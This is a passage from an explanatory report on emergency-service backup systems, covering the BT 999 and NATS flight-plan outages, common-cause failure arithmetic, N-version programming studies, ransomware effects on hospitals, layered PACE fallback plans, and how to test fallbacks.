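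BT corrected the configuration error, improved its fault monitoring, simplified the switch to the backup and wrote clear instructions for it. It also committed to adding the backup's missing functions, including location data. In July 2023 the organisations that run the 999 service agreed a common procedure for notifying one another, with public messages prepared in advance.

BT's three clusters were meant to give its main system spare capacity, and they did, because each could carry the whole load. But BT had no way to tell which cluster was faulty and no reliable way to switch away from all three. These repairs address those two problems.

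### One flight plan stops two systems

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for air travel, a single flight plan stopped the software that processes flight plans for UK airspace. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, had an independent panel investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) sets out what happened:

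1. An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan listed waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Most have five-letter codes, but some older ones have only three, and more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another.
2. Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates air traffic across Europe, converted the plan to a European format and added extra waypoints.
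3. The NATS software found the point at which the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
4. The next candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software accepted the match.
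5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that no wrong information would reach controllers.
6. The backup took over, processed the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. From 8:32 a.m., staff had to enter flight plans by hand. The software typically handled about 800 plans an hour at busy times and up to 900 at peaks, but staff could enter only about 60. They had seven terminals, which works out at one plan every seven minutes per terminal. The other main control centre, in Prestwick, had more terminals, but nobody there had been trained to enter a complete plan.

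Controllers still had flight information at first because their own system held four hours of processed data. That data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so staff spent most of their effort updating flights already in the air. NATS also limited departures, first to 360 flights an hour for all UK airspace at 11:00 a.m., then to 60 at around 12:30 p.m. and 30 at 1:00 p.m.

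No safety incident resulted, so the staff-run backup protected the passengers in the air. But the outage affected more than 700,000 people, some of them for days, and the panel estimated its total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Why the repair took six hours

The plan that stopped the software stayed at the front of an electronic queue, because the queue released a message only after the next system had finished processing it. Every time engineers restarted and reconnected the software, the queue sent the same plan and the software stopped again.

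Staffing arrangements added further delay. The engineer on site could do little more than basic checks and restarts. The specialist was on call at home because of the holiday and took an hour and a half to reach the building after remote repairs failed. NATS did not seek help from its most expert engineers for more than three hours, or from the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four. The company estimated that it found the answer within 30 minutes of being contacted. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and the last flight limits ended at 6:03 p.m.

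The panel asked whether more people could have covered for the software. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, working around the clock during the busiest seven months, could do 80% of the software's work for £10.75 million a year. The panel accepted that this was too expensive to justify and less safe, because so much typing would produce more errors. At NATS's estimate, the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented the entire cost of an outage this expensive at least once every seven to nine years. The system had then been in use for about five years, too short a time to show how often to expect such an outage. Airlines bore about £65 million of the cost, so NATS would have been paying mainly to protect other companies.

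### Should the backup have received the same plan?

The main and backup systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware faults and broken connections, and the arrangement was sensible for those, but it offered no protection against a mistake in the program's logic.

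NATS defended the decision to stop the software. The program could not distinguish one faulty plan from many, and stopping raised an alarm that engineers could investigate. Frequentis Comsoft added that discarding a message is risky, because later messages may amend it. The panel still thought the system should have set the bad plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should not have let the backup process a plan that had just stopped the main system.

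The panel has the better argument. The system could have set the plan aside without losing it, since a member of staff could have typed it in within minutes. A limit could address NATS's worry about many faulty plans. For example, the system could stop if it set aside more than three in an hour.

In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software had a check that would have detected the nonsensical result, sent the plan to staff and continued with the others. Frequentis Comsoft largely rewrote the software in 2021 to allow for a change in the airspace run from Prestwick, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known that the check existed. Nobody had listed it as a requirement, so testing the new software against its requirements would not have shown that it was missing.

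NATS said that the software had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because before 2021 a similar plan would have joined the small number that staff corrected by hand every day, and might have attracted no attention.

### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables both the normal system and its backup. The effect on reliability is easy to underestimate. If two systems each fail one time in 100 when needed, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000 (100 × 100).

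Now let a tenth of each system's failures come from causes that affect both. Shared causes then disable the pair once in 1,000 demands. The remaining failures coincide by chance only about once in 12,000. Together they make

*P* = *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

where *p* is the chance that one system fails and *β* (beta) is the share of failures with a common cause. With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, *P* is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 925 demands. The pair fails almost eleven times as often as the calculation for independent systems predicts, although nine failures in ten are still independent.

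| Arrangement | Share of failures with a common cause | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| One system | – | 1 in 100 |
| Two systems | 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two systems | 5% | 1 in 1,694 |
| Two systems | 10% | 1 in 925 |
| Three systems | 10% | 1 in 999 |
| Two systems | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The row for three systems is based on the assumption that a shared fault disables all three. The third system adds almost no protection, because it helps only with failures that were already unlikely to coincide. Cutting the share of failures that have a common cause from 10% to 5% improves the result far more than adding another system.

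A manager cannot look up *β* in a specification, and it differs between types of fault. NATS's two systems may have had a low *β* for power cuts and broken disks. For an error in the program's logic, it was 100%, so the backup gave no protection, as in the last row.

### Why separately written software still shares faults

One way to lower the share of common faults is to have different people write the backup's software. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. In its usual form, several versions process the same input and the system accepts the majority answer. The case for it depends on the assumption that programmers who work separately make different mistakes.

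*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. The programs used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly checked 28th program.

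Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

A shared teacher or campus did not explain why programs had faults in common, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of them, so the Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia one.

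Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also thought that testing may remove unusual mistakes more readily than common misunderstandings.

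The NATS failure fits the first explanation. NATS had told its supplier that the software must cope with duplicate waypoints, but the supplier found the coding more complex than expected and missed the necessary logic. A second supplier working from the same requirements would have faced the same difficulty and could have missed it too.

Knight and Leveson said that their experiment does not show separate versions to be worthless. By their published counts, a program chosen at random failed about 700 times in a million tests, while two chosen at random failed together about 13 times. A second version therefore cut failures about fiftyfold on average, compared with about 1,900-fold if the versions had failed independently. A second identical copy would not have cut failures at all, because it would have failed on the same tests.

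These figures come from one small problem. The longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson noted, however, that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), repeated the experiment with programs written by AI tools from five vendors. The tools produced 23 programs in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code compares the joint failures with the number expected from independent programs:

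| Programming language | Expected joint failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Python | 57 | 424 |
| Rust | 6 | 424 |

The observed figures are almost identical, which suggests that programs in all three languages failed mostly the same tests. If so, the shared mistakes came from how the tools interpreted the problem, not from the programming language. Two AI models that rank emergency calls could share errors in the same way.

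Separate programs can also check each other. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree for too long. A Swedish railway turned its signals red when its two programs gave different answers. Both systems have a safe state. Air traffic control has one too, because aircraft can wait on the ground, but a 999 service does not, because refusing every call would itself cause harm.

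Cost is the main obstacle to separate software. NATS uses it for its most safety-critical systems, including radar and radio, but neither NATS nor its supplier knew of any air traffic service that uses it for flight plans. The panel recommended that NATS review which systems have it and explain why the others do not.

### Other things that a backup can share

**Power** is the dependency that services seem to handle best. The UK government says BT and the emergency control rooms can work for days without mains electricity. But Triple Zero Victoria's dispatch software went down in October 2025 because one centre lost power.

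A shared **network** route is harder to see, because connections on separate contracts or cables may pass through the same building. From May 2011 to December 2015, all emergency calls from customers of the British phone company KCOM depended on one BT exchange in York, according to Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision of contravention of General Condition 3.1*. A service can check for this by asking its suppliers to trace the physical path of each connection, including the parts they rent from others.

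If the main system and the backup have the same **supplier**, they may also depend on the same few experts. The people who best understood how NATS's flight plan software and message queue worked together were at Frequentis Comsoft. The panel was told that the staff who know the old systems will have retired by 2030, when NATS expects to have a replacement. NATS first planned to install one in the 2000s, then in 2015. Further delay would leave the main system and its backup without the people needed to maintain them.

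Configuration errors reach the backup when staff copy the same settings to both systems. In August 2024, Washington's contractor sent its change to every device, so moving to a spare desk would not have helped. Services can update the main system first and leave the backup on its old settings until the new ones have worked for a week or so. Until then, the two systems differ slightly, and any repair the backup also needs arrives late.

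**Security software** is a particular risk because it runs on nearly every computer and often updates itself automatically. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers. A backup in another city, with its own power and network, would have failed too if it ran the same security program and took the update at the same time. Delaying updates on the backup avoids this but leaves the backup exposed for longer to attacks the update was meant to stop. A delay of a few hours is probably a reasonable compromise for routine updates.

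Shared data can do the same damage, as happened with Telstra's two databases in March 2024. Putting the second database in a separate building would not have helped.

### Four ways for a software backup to fail

These outages went wrong at different points, so buying another backup would help with only some of the problems.

| Failure | Example | Would another backup have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger: nobody starts the switch | The US outage of 2014, when a working hub in Miami stood unused for about six hours | No |
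| Failed switch: calls or data do not reach the backup | BT, 7:31 to 8:50 a.m. | Only if the engineers could reach it by a simpler procedure |
| Shared fault: the same cause stops both systems | NATS, within about 20 seconds | Only if it did not share the fault |
| Too little capacity or function: the backup runs but cannot do the whole job | BT, 8:50 a.m. to 4:56 p.m. | Yes, if it could share the load or supply the missing data |

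A backup has to avoid all four failures to restore normal service. If it avoids each one nine times in ten, it succeeds in about 66% of emergencies (0.9⁴). Eliminating one failure completely raises that to 73%. A service that spends its whole budget on a larger backup, which addresses only one of the failures, would therefore still lack an adequate backup in more than a quarter of emergencies.

Early failures can also hide later ones. On 25 June 2023, the backup's lack of capacity could not affect anyone until the switch to it worked, and by then callers had been unable to get through for over an hour.

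## How well do backups serve people, and how should they be layered?

A backup that starts on time and keeps running can still serve people worse than the system it replaces. Some of the best measurements come from American hospitals, because insurance claims show who received treatment and who died even when a hospital's own records are offline. Most of the evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals use software to lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to unlock them.

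### Deaths in hospitals under attack

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) estimates how much ransomware raises the death rate in US hospitals, using claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

A hospital under attack often sends ambulances elsewhere, so its new patients may differ from its usual ones. The researchers therefore looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. Such people tend to be sicker than average, because a long stay is more likely than a short one to include any given day. To allow for that, the researchers worked in three steps:

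1. At attacked hospitals, they measured the gap in death rates between patients who were there on the day of the attack and patients whose stay had begun and ended in the five weeks before.
2. They measured the same gap at similar hospitals in other parts of the state that had not been under attack.
3. They subtracted the second result from the first.

Neprash and colleagues estimated the difference at 1.27 percentage points, a 34% rise on an average death rate of 3.74%. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, the rise was 1.40 points on 3.64%, or 38%. Both estimates imply about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.27-point estimate is wide, from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Leaving out the two largest attacks gave an estimate of 1.15 points, so those two do not explain the result.

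The size of the effect depends on the comparison used. In the draft, comparison with unattacked hospitals gave an effect of 0.77 points, which was only marginally significant. The draft also reported no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some of the extra patients who died in hospital might therefore have died soon after discharge in normal times, though the 30-day count includes deaths from many other causes, which could hide a real increase.

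Patient volume at hospitals hit by ransomware also fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Ambulance arrivals at their emergency departments fell by 26%, according to the draft paper.

### Effects on neighbouring hospitals

Those ambulances have to go to other hospitals. On 1 May 2021, ransomware struck a group of four hospitals in San Diego County, California, that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. Staff used paper records, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different organisation and had working computers.

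| At the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients a day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in the period | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 2.6% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Median stay of patients later admitted | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
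| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time to a scan for suspected stroke | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

The number of strokes doubled, but patients with a suspected stroke still got their scans as quickly as before. The departments protected their most urgent work, while other patients waited longer and the share who gave up waiting doubled. The study had no comparison group, and the numbers stayed above their old level after the attack, so something else may have caused part of the increase.

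*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals over the same weeks. Among people whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital, four of 10 survived with good brain function in the weeks before the attack, one of 22 during it, and five of 12 afterwards.

This large fall is based on very few people. One more good outcome among the 22 would have raised the *p*-value from 0.02 to about 0.06 in an exact test, just above the usual threshold for significance. Pham and colleagues suggested that longer ambulance journeys or crowded wards could be responsible, but they lacked complete data on journey times and on whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation.

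Across the country, Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals. Their estimate for hospitals in the same region was 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. Both findings can be right, because a typical attack probably displaces fewer patients than San Diego's did, and patients already on a ward do not depend on an ambulance arriving quickly.

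Short cyberattacks may do less damage. WannaCry, which infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service in 2017, stopped in less than a day. Dameff and colleagues cite an analysis of the attack that found no difference in mortality, although admissions fell.

### Harm from the outage and quality of the fallback

These figures compare care during an outage with normal care, so they don't measure how much the hospitals' fallbacks helped. That would require comparing care during an outage with and without a fallback.

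Comparing death rates in normal times and while staff work on paper does not show how good the paper fallback is, because it leaves out how many patients would have died with no fallback. Suppose that 37 of every 1,000 patients die in normal times and 50 die while staff work on paper. If 80 would have died with no fallback, the paper system prevented 30 of 43 possible extra deaths, or 70%. If only 55 would have died, it prevented five of 18, or 28%.

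In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies, 40 of them qualitative, and found the outcomes too different to combine. They listed 132 harms from these studies and 184 from posts on Reddit, such as nurses giving patients bells and whistles after the call alarms failed. Hospitals can use such a list to see what to prepare for, but not to estimate how often each harm happens.

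Neprash and colleagues built a comparison group from hospitals that had escaped attack, so Straw and colleagues went too far when they also wrote that no unexposed comparison group exists for real cyberattacks. But none of the studies described here compares patients served by a staff-run backup with similar patients served by a software backup, so they provide no controlled evidence that either kind is safer.

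A simple comparison of paper and software backups in past outages would be biased against paper. Many services turn to paper only after their software backup has failed, so the outages they handle on paper include the worst ones. Services that can afford a good software backup may also have more staff.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 came closer to a fair test, because a single faulty update hit many hospitals on the same day. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning the internet addresses of US hospitals to detect ransomware (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). Immediately after the update, they saw disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). They classed 239 of the 1,098 affected services as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospital services in one set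 of internet scans recovered within six hours, but 8% took more than 48 hours.

These scans show which systems stopped responding, but not what staff did about it or whether patients were harmed. A hospital could have lost its outside connection while its wards carried on as usual. Researchers could learn more by asking the 759 hospitals which fallback each used and linking the answers to data on deaths and delays.

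### Staff-run and software backups compared

Without controlled studies, the comparison has to rest on single outages and on arithmetic.

| | Staff-run backup | Software backup |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of takeover | Starts within minutes, but reaches full capacity only when extra staff arrive | Seconds if the switch is automatic and works; more than an hour for 999 in 2023 |
| Capacity | Falls as calls take longer: six people clear 45 calls an hour instead of 90 if handling time doubles | Up to the normal load if its owner has built it for that |
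| Information lost | Live vehicle positions, some location data and most automatic checks | Whatever the backup lacks, such as location data in BT's case |
| Dependence on practice | High for everyone in the room | Low for call takers, high for the engineers who make the switch |
| Exposure to the original fault | Low for software errors, high if the telephones or the building fail | High if it shares programs, settings, data or cables with the main system |
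| Long outages | Staff tire, and records to be typed in later pile up | Can run for days, but the service has no spare system in the meantime |

The last row matters most after a cyberattack. Hospitals forced onto downtime procedures by an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article that takes the figure from another source. A control room that receives 60 calls an hour would fill in 1,440 cards a day. At an assumed three minutes per card, typing in one day's cards afterwards would take 72 hours of work. If the room also needed five extra call takers around the clock, it would need about 22 more employees for as long as the outage lasted.

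### Planning in layers

A service that has both kinds of backup needs to decide in advance which to use first, and what to do if neither works. PACE, a scheme from military communications planning, provides a simple way to write this down. The letters stand for four means of doing the same job:

- **Primary** is the normal system.
- **Alternate** does the job about as well.
- **Contingency** does it more slowly or with less information.
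- **Emergency** keeps only the most vital part of the service going.

Four backups are no use if one event can disable them all. Suppose a software backup works in 66% of emergencies, as in the earlier calculation, and a paper system works in 90%. If their failures are independent, both fail in 3.4% of emergencies. If a fire, severed cable or similar event also disables the whole building in 5% of emergencies, the service has no backup in 8.3%. A further layer that works in 80% of cases cuts this to 5.7% if it is in the same building, and to 1.7% if it is elsewhere.

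A control room also needs a backup plan for each function, because one can fail while the others still work. If the radio fails, dispatchers need another way to reach crews, such as mobile phones.

### An example plan

In this illustration, a centre with six call takers receives 60 calls an hour, each lasting four minutes. A neighbouring centre receives the same number of calls and has eight call takers. The figures come from the same queueing formula as the earlier staffing calculation.

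| Layer | Arrangement | Trigger | Owner | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Normal CAD and telephones | None (normal work) | Shift supervisor | 60 calls an hour with six call takers; average wait 34 seconds |
| Alternate | Standby CAD at another site, on a separate network | CAD frozen at half the desks for two minutes | Shift supervisor gives the order; duty technician makes the switch | 60 an hour with seven call takers; average wait 49 seconds |
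| Contingency | Paper cards, printed case lists and radio | Begins with the order to switch; becomes the main method if the standby is not working after ten minutes | Deputy supervisor | 45 an hour with six call takers; 60 with eleven |
| Emergency | Neighbouring centre answers the calls | Telephones dead for two minutes, or the building unsafe | Shift supervisor, under an agreement signed beforehand | 30 an hour at first; 60 once three call takers have moved there |

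In the example, the standby lacks automatic location data, which lengthens each call to five minutes, so the alternate layer needs a seventh call taker. With only six, the average wait would be three minutes. The seventh could be a spare supervisor or trainer who can take calls.

Staff start filling in paper cards at the same moment as the switch, much as Santa Barbara's dispatchers start their paper log immediately. If the switch succeeds, typing up the cards afterwards takes only a few minutes.

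The plan also needs to name who is responsible for the return to normal. In *When a cyberattack becomes a public safety incident*, a column for police leaders, Pseftis has commanders decide when to start manual procedures and which services come first, while a designated technical manager isolates or reconnects the computers. Pseftis recommends listing these responsibilities on one page and warns against restoring a system merely because it starts up.

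The neighbour can give only limited help. With eight call takers and 60 calls an hour of its own, it answers in under four seconds on average. It could take 30 more calls an hour, but the average wait would rise to about 43 seconds for everyone, including its own residents. San Diego's neighbouring emergency departments had much the same experience. If the neighbour tried to take all 60 extra calls, its call takers would have no slack and the queue would keep growing.

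Moving three call takers across would cut the average wait to about 20 seconds, if the neighbour had spare desks. But the neighbour's staff cannot see the first centre's vehicles. If passing on the details added two minutes to each transferred call, the average wait would exceed three minutes, even with the extra people. The first centre should also send dispatchers, so call takers can pass cases to them in person.

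The partner centre also has to be unlikely to fail at the same time. Two centres that use the same CAD system can exchange cases easily, but one bad update may stop both. The safest partner may be a more distant centre with a different supplier, although its staff will know less about local roads. A centre could sign agreements with one partner of each kind.

### Five outages compared with the scheme

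Early on a Wednesday in January 2024, after routine patching, staff discovered that the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system shared by four emergency call centres in the Portland, Oregon, area had failed. All four centres used a backup CAD until noon on Thursday, according to Clackamas County, one of the partners. The county said there was "no impact to the public", but this is the agencies' own assessment and includes no response times.

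The backup did what an alternate layer should do, and it lasted long enough to spare the centres many cards. The patch is an obvious possible cause of the failure, though the technical teams had not identified the cause when they announced the repair. If the patch was the cause, the backup probably kept working because nobody had applied the patch to it. Because the four centres shared a system, none could have relied on the others for a working CAD if the backup had failed.

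Shortly after 6 p.m. on a Thursday in February 2026, the platform that the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department uses to handle 911 calls stopped working. The Los Angeles Times' *911 system goes down across L.A. County Sheriff’s Department areas overnight* reports that calls went automatically to the business lines of patrol stations until about 7:20 the next morning. Some stations also accepted text messages, and the department asked people to include their exact location.

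An automatic reroute saves the minutes a supervisor would need to decide. But a business line is better described as a contingency than an alternate, because it may not supply a caller's location or reach a trained call taker. According to a caption in the same article, the outage also affected direct business lines, so it is uncertain how many calls got through. The department neither owned nor maintained the platform, so any time limit for repairs would have to be in its contract with the supplier.

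During a ransomware attack in 2023, call takers in Dallas, Texas, used backup procedures they had practised, and dispatchers sent crews by radio. The city checked about 1,900 police and fire mobile devices before reconnecting them to the dispatch system, according to Pseftis. Checking that many devices takes time, and the paper backup has to last until it is finished. The account supports the view that practised staff can keep a large city's service going, but it doesn't show how well they did so because it includes no figures for delays.

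A ransomware attack the same year on rural Curry County, Oregon, exposed gaps that a backup plan limited to calls would miss. The 911 centre could still take calls and talk to crews by radio, but officers could not check warrants or number plates, or book anyone into the county jail. Each of those tasks needed its own backup, such as a neighbouring county willing to run the checks by phone.

At about 8:30 p.m. on a Wednesday in October 2026, police dispatchers in Oakland, California, saw their CAD system freeze, then found that their telephone and internet lines were dead, according to CBS News' *Oakland 911 system goes down, calls rerouted to Alameda County*. KTVU's *Oakland 911 disruption* reports damage to both fibre-optic and copper lines. The police chief, James Beere, said the outage had compromised both of the department's fallback systems. Police were investigating whether a crime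 was to blame.

A digger or a saboteur can cut fibre and copper lines at once if they share a trench, so the two may not be separate layers of backup. It was unclear from the first reports whether Oakland's lines shared a trench, or what the two fallback systems were.

At about 9:45 p.m. the department transferred its 911 calls to the county sheriff's office and the fire department's dispatch centre. Police dispatchers went to sit beside their county colleagues and took the Oakland calls. Capacity was limited, so police responded only to top-priority calls, while fire dispatchers could still handle every fire and medical call.

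The emergency layer took 75 minutes to start, but it worked once it did, and seating the dispatchers together removed the relay that makes a neighbour's help so slow. At 60 calls an hour, the example centre would miss 75 calls in that time, compared with perhaps ten if its supervisor followed the two-minute trigger and the phone company redirected the lines within another eight minutes. People with less urgent problems got no police response. A sheriff's sergeant said that nobody had reported delays caused by the disruption, which may be true of the urgent calls.

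On a Monday evening in September 2026, technical problems impaired the Atlanta 911 centre's ability to take calls and send crews. Officials told people to go straight to the nearest hospital, police precinct or fire station, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta 911 is down*. Fox 5 also published other numbers to call, including the police non-emergency line and the fire department's headquarters. Its early report did not give the cause or expected length of the outage.

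Going in person needs no telephone network, software or control room, so it can work when every other layer has failed. It suits someone with a deep cut and a friend with a car, but not someone who lives alone and has had a stroke. Driving a patient in cardiac arrest to hospital means stopping chest compressions, unless a passenger can continue them.

People also have to know about the backup. Someone who calls 911 and hears nothing may not think to check the news. If the fault allows it, phone companies could play a recorded message to callers whose calls fail. Crews leave when they have a call, so a city that plans to have people walk into its fire stations for help should keep one person at each with a radio and a first-aid kit.

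## How can a fallback be tested before it is needed?

The reliability figures in the layered plan, such as a 90% chance that the paper system works in an emergency, were assumptions. A service can replace them with evidence by testing each layer, but some tests are far more informative than others.

### Six kinds of test

In a **document check**, someone compares the written plan with the facts, checking whether the named managers still work there, the cards are in the cupboard, and the spare laptop has the current software. This takes little effort and can expose contradictions. South East Coast Ambulance Service's paper procedure, for example, has three different instructions about who should listen to the radio channel on which other ambulance services pass on cases. One passage assigns this to the gate keeper, another to the coordinator of the volunteer responders, and the third lets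 a team leader choose someone. The gate keeper also has to check the first paper cards. A careful reader can spot these conflicts, but someone has to dial the numbers to find errors like those in Telstra's contact list.

In a **discussion exercise**, the people who would run the fallback talk through an imagined outage. This can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to act, if both take part. Before the 999 outage of June 2023, BT and the emergency services tested their plans regularly, but the UK government's review found that they often did so within a single company or control room. Such tests could not show that the 999 partners lacked a common procedure for alerting one another. The partners first tested and adopted one that July. The review also recommended a national exercise covering the response, each partner's responsibilities and the advice to the public.

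Discussion is a poor guide to how long a fallback takes, because a step that is quickly described, such as "then we ring the supplier", may take half an hour.

In a **timed walk-through**, staff carry out the fallback steps in the real room, without real callers, while someone times them. This can reveal problems such as a locked cupboard, a flat laptop battery or a desk blocking the runner's route. It does not show what happens when calls arrive faster than staff can write them down.

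Simulating a realistic call volume tests whether a paper fallback can handle the load. Volunteers phone in scripted emergencies, and staff answer, triage and dispatch on paper. At 60 calls an hour and eight minutes a call, an average of eight volunteers would be on the telephone at once. A test at 100 calls an hour would need at least 14. The higher rate is worth testing because London's paper system coped with normal daytime load but failed at a little under twice that. The simulation also has to run long enough for a backlog to become obvious. At 60 calls an hour, six call takers working on paper would fall behind by 15 calls an hour, so after ten minutes only two or three callers would be waiting and the system would seem to work.

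In a **planned live switch**, the service moves real calls to the backup at an announced time, usually a quiet one, with extra staff present. This can find faults in the switch itself, such as the one that stopped BT's engineers, and show whether location data still arrives. But staff know the system is about to stop, so the test doesn't show how quickly they would notice a real failure. A switch at 4 a.m. also shows little about whether the backup can handle the number of calls that arrive at 6 p.m.

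An **unannounced switch** tests detection, the decision to fall back and the staff on duty. When done with real calls, it is the most realistic of the six tests and the most dangerous. A safer version freezes the screens of a few staff taking simulated calls while their colleagues handle real ones.

These tests probably would not have exposed the fault that stopped the NATS flight plan software in August 2023, because both the primary and backup systems worked until a particular flight plan arrived. To find such faults, engineers have to feed unusual and corrupted inputs to a copy of the system that is not in live use.

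### What a live test puts at risk

Suppose a service receives three calls a minute at 4 a.m. and has a backup with a 10% chance of failing. If the backup fails during a planned switch and staff take ten minutes to return to the main system, the service loses 30 calls. The expected loss is 10% of that, or three calls.

Without the test, the fault would remain until a real outage. In the earlier example, a backup that failed for an hour at ten calls a minute lost 600 calls. If real outages happen every two years and the backup has a 10% chance of failing each time, an average of 30 calls a year would be lost. A yearly test that found and removed the fault would therefore save many more calls than it put at risk.

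The calculation depends on staff being able to switch back. In April 2017, London planned to work on paper for one night, but the upgrade failed, so staff stayed on paper until the afternoon. A service should use a test system to practise switching back before it moves any real callers.

A service can also test its backup by moving only some live calls to it. If 5% of calls go to the backup, a ten-minute failure at 4 a.m. would affect one or two callers, and most people who redialled would reach the main system. This makes a monthly live test much easier to justify. But a backup that handles 5% of calls may fail under the full load, so the service also needs a capacity test. Engineers can run one without live callers by replaying a busy hour's traffic on the backup.

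### How fast is fast enough?

A drill shows how long the fallback takes, and the service has to decide whether that is fast enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced the same question about fires. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged cables for both the main safety equipment and its backup, new rules required plants to separate the two sets of equipment or put fire barriers between them. Some plants instead relied on staff to go to valves and circuit breakers during a fire and operate them by hand.

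NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) explains how to judge plans that rely on manual action. An action is feasible if staff have shown that they can complete it in the time available. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. Succeeding once in three attempts shows that an action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

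The method uses four points in time:

1. **T0**: staff receive the first sign of a fire.
2. **T1**: they have confirmed the fire and found where it is.
3. **T2**: they have completed the action and checked that it worked.
4. **T3**: the time available runs out, on a cautious estimate.

The time margin, T3 minus T2, has to cover everything that could make the response slower in a real emergency than in the drill, such as smoke, a stiff valve, a faulty radio, or a less experienced or more frightened crew.

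Several of the drill's conditions are meant to stop managers from making it too easy. Managers should choose a crew at random, not the one that trained most recently, and use the minimum number of staff. Nobody should gather the tools beforehand. Anyone who would have to come from elsewhere should start from their normal workplace, and the time they take to finish what they are doing should count. Nobody counted in the plan should have another job during the emergency, such as firefighting.

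To find out how much margin is enough, the NRC convened six experts in 2004 and gave them example fires. One response took 24 minutes in an imagined drill, and the experts estimated that it would take between 28 and 46 minutes in a real fire. Closing one valve by hand took four minutes in the drill, and the estimates ran from five to 14. After several examples, the panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the drill time.

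The NRC presents this factor of two as an illustration, not a rule. It rests on the judgement of six people, and the NRC warns that a dominant member can sway such a panel. Still, doubling is an easy starting point for a service with no data of its own. Once the service has run a few dozen drills, it can use the slowest of its own times instead.

### A call centre loses its CAD

The method has to change slightly for a call centre. The NRC measures time from the first sign of fire, but callers can come to harm before anyone notices a software fault, so a call centre test measures time from the start of the fault.

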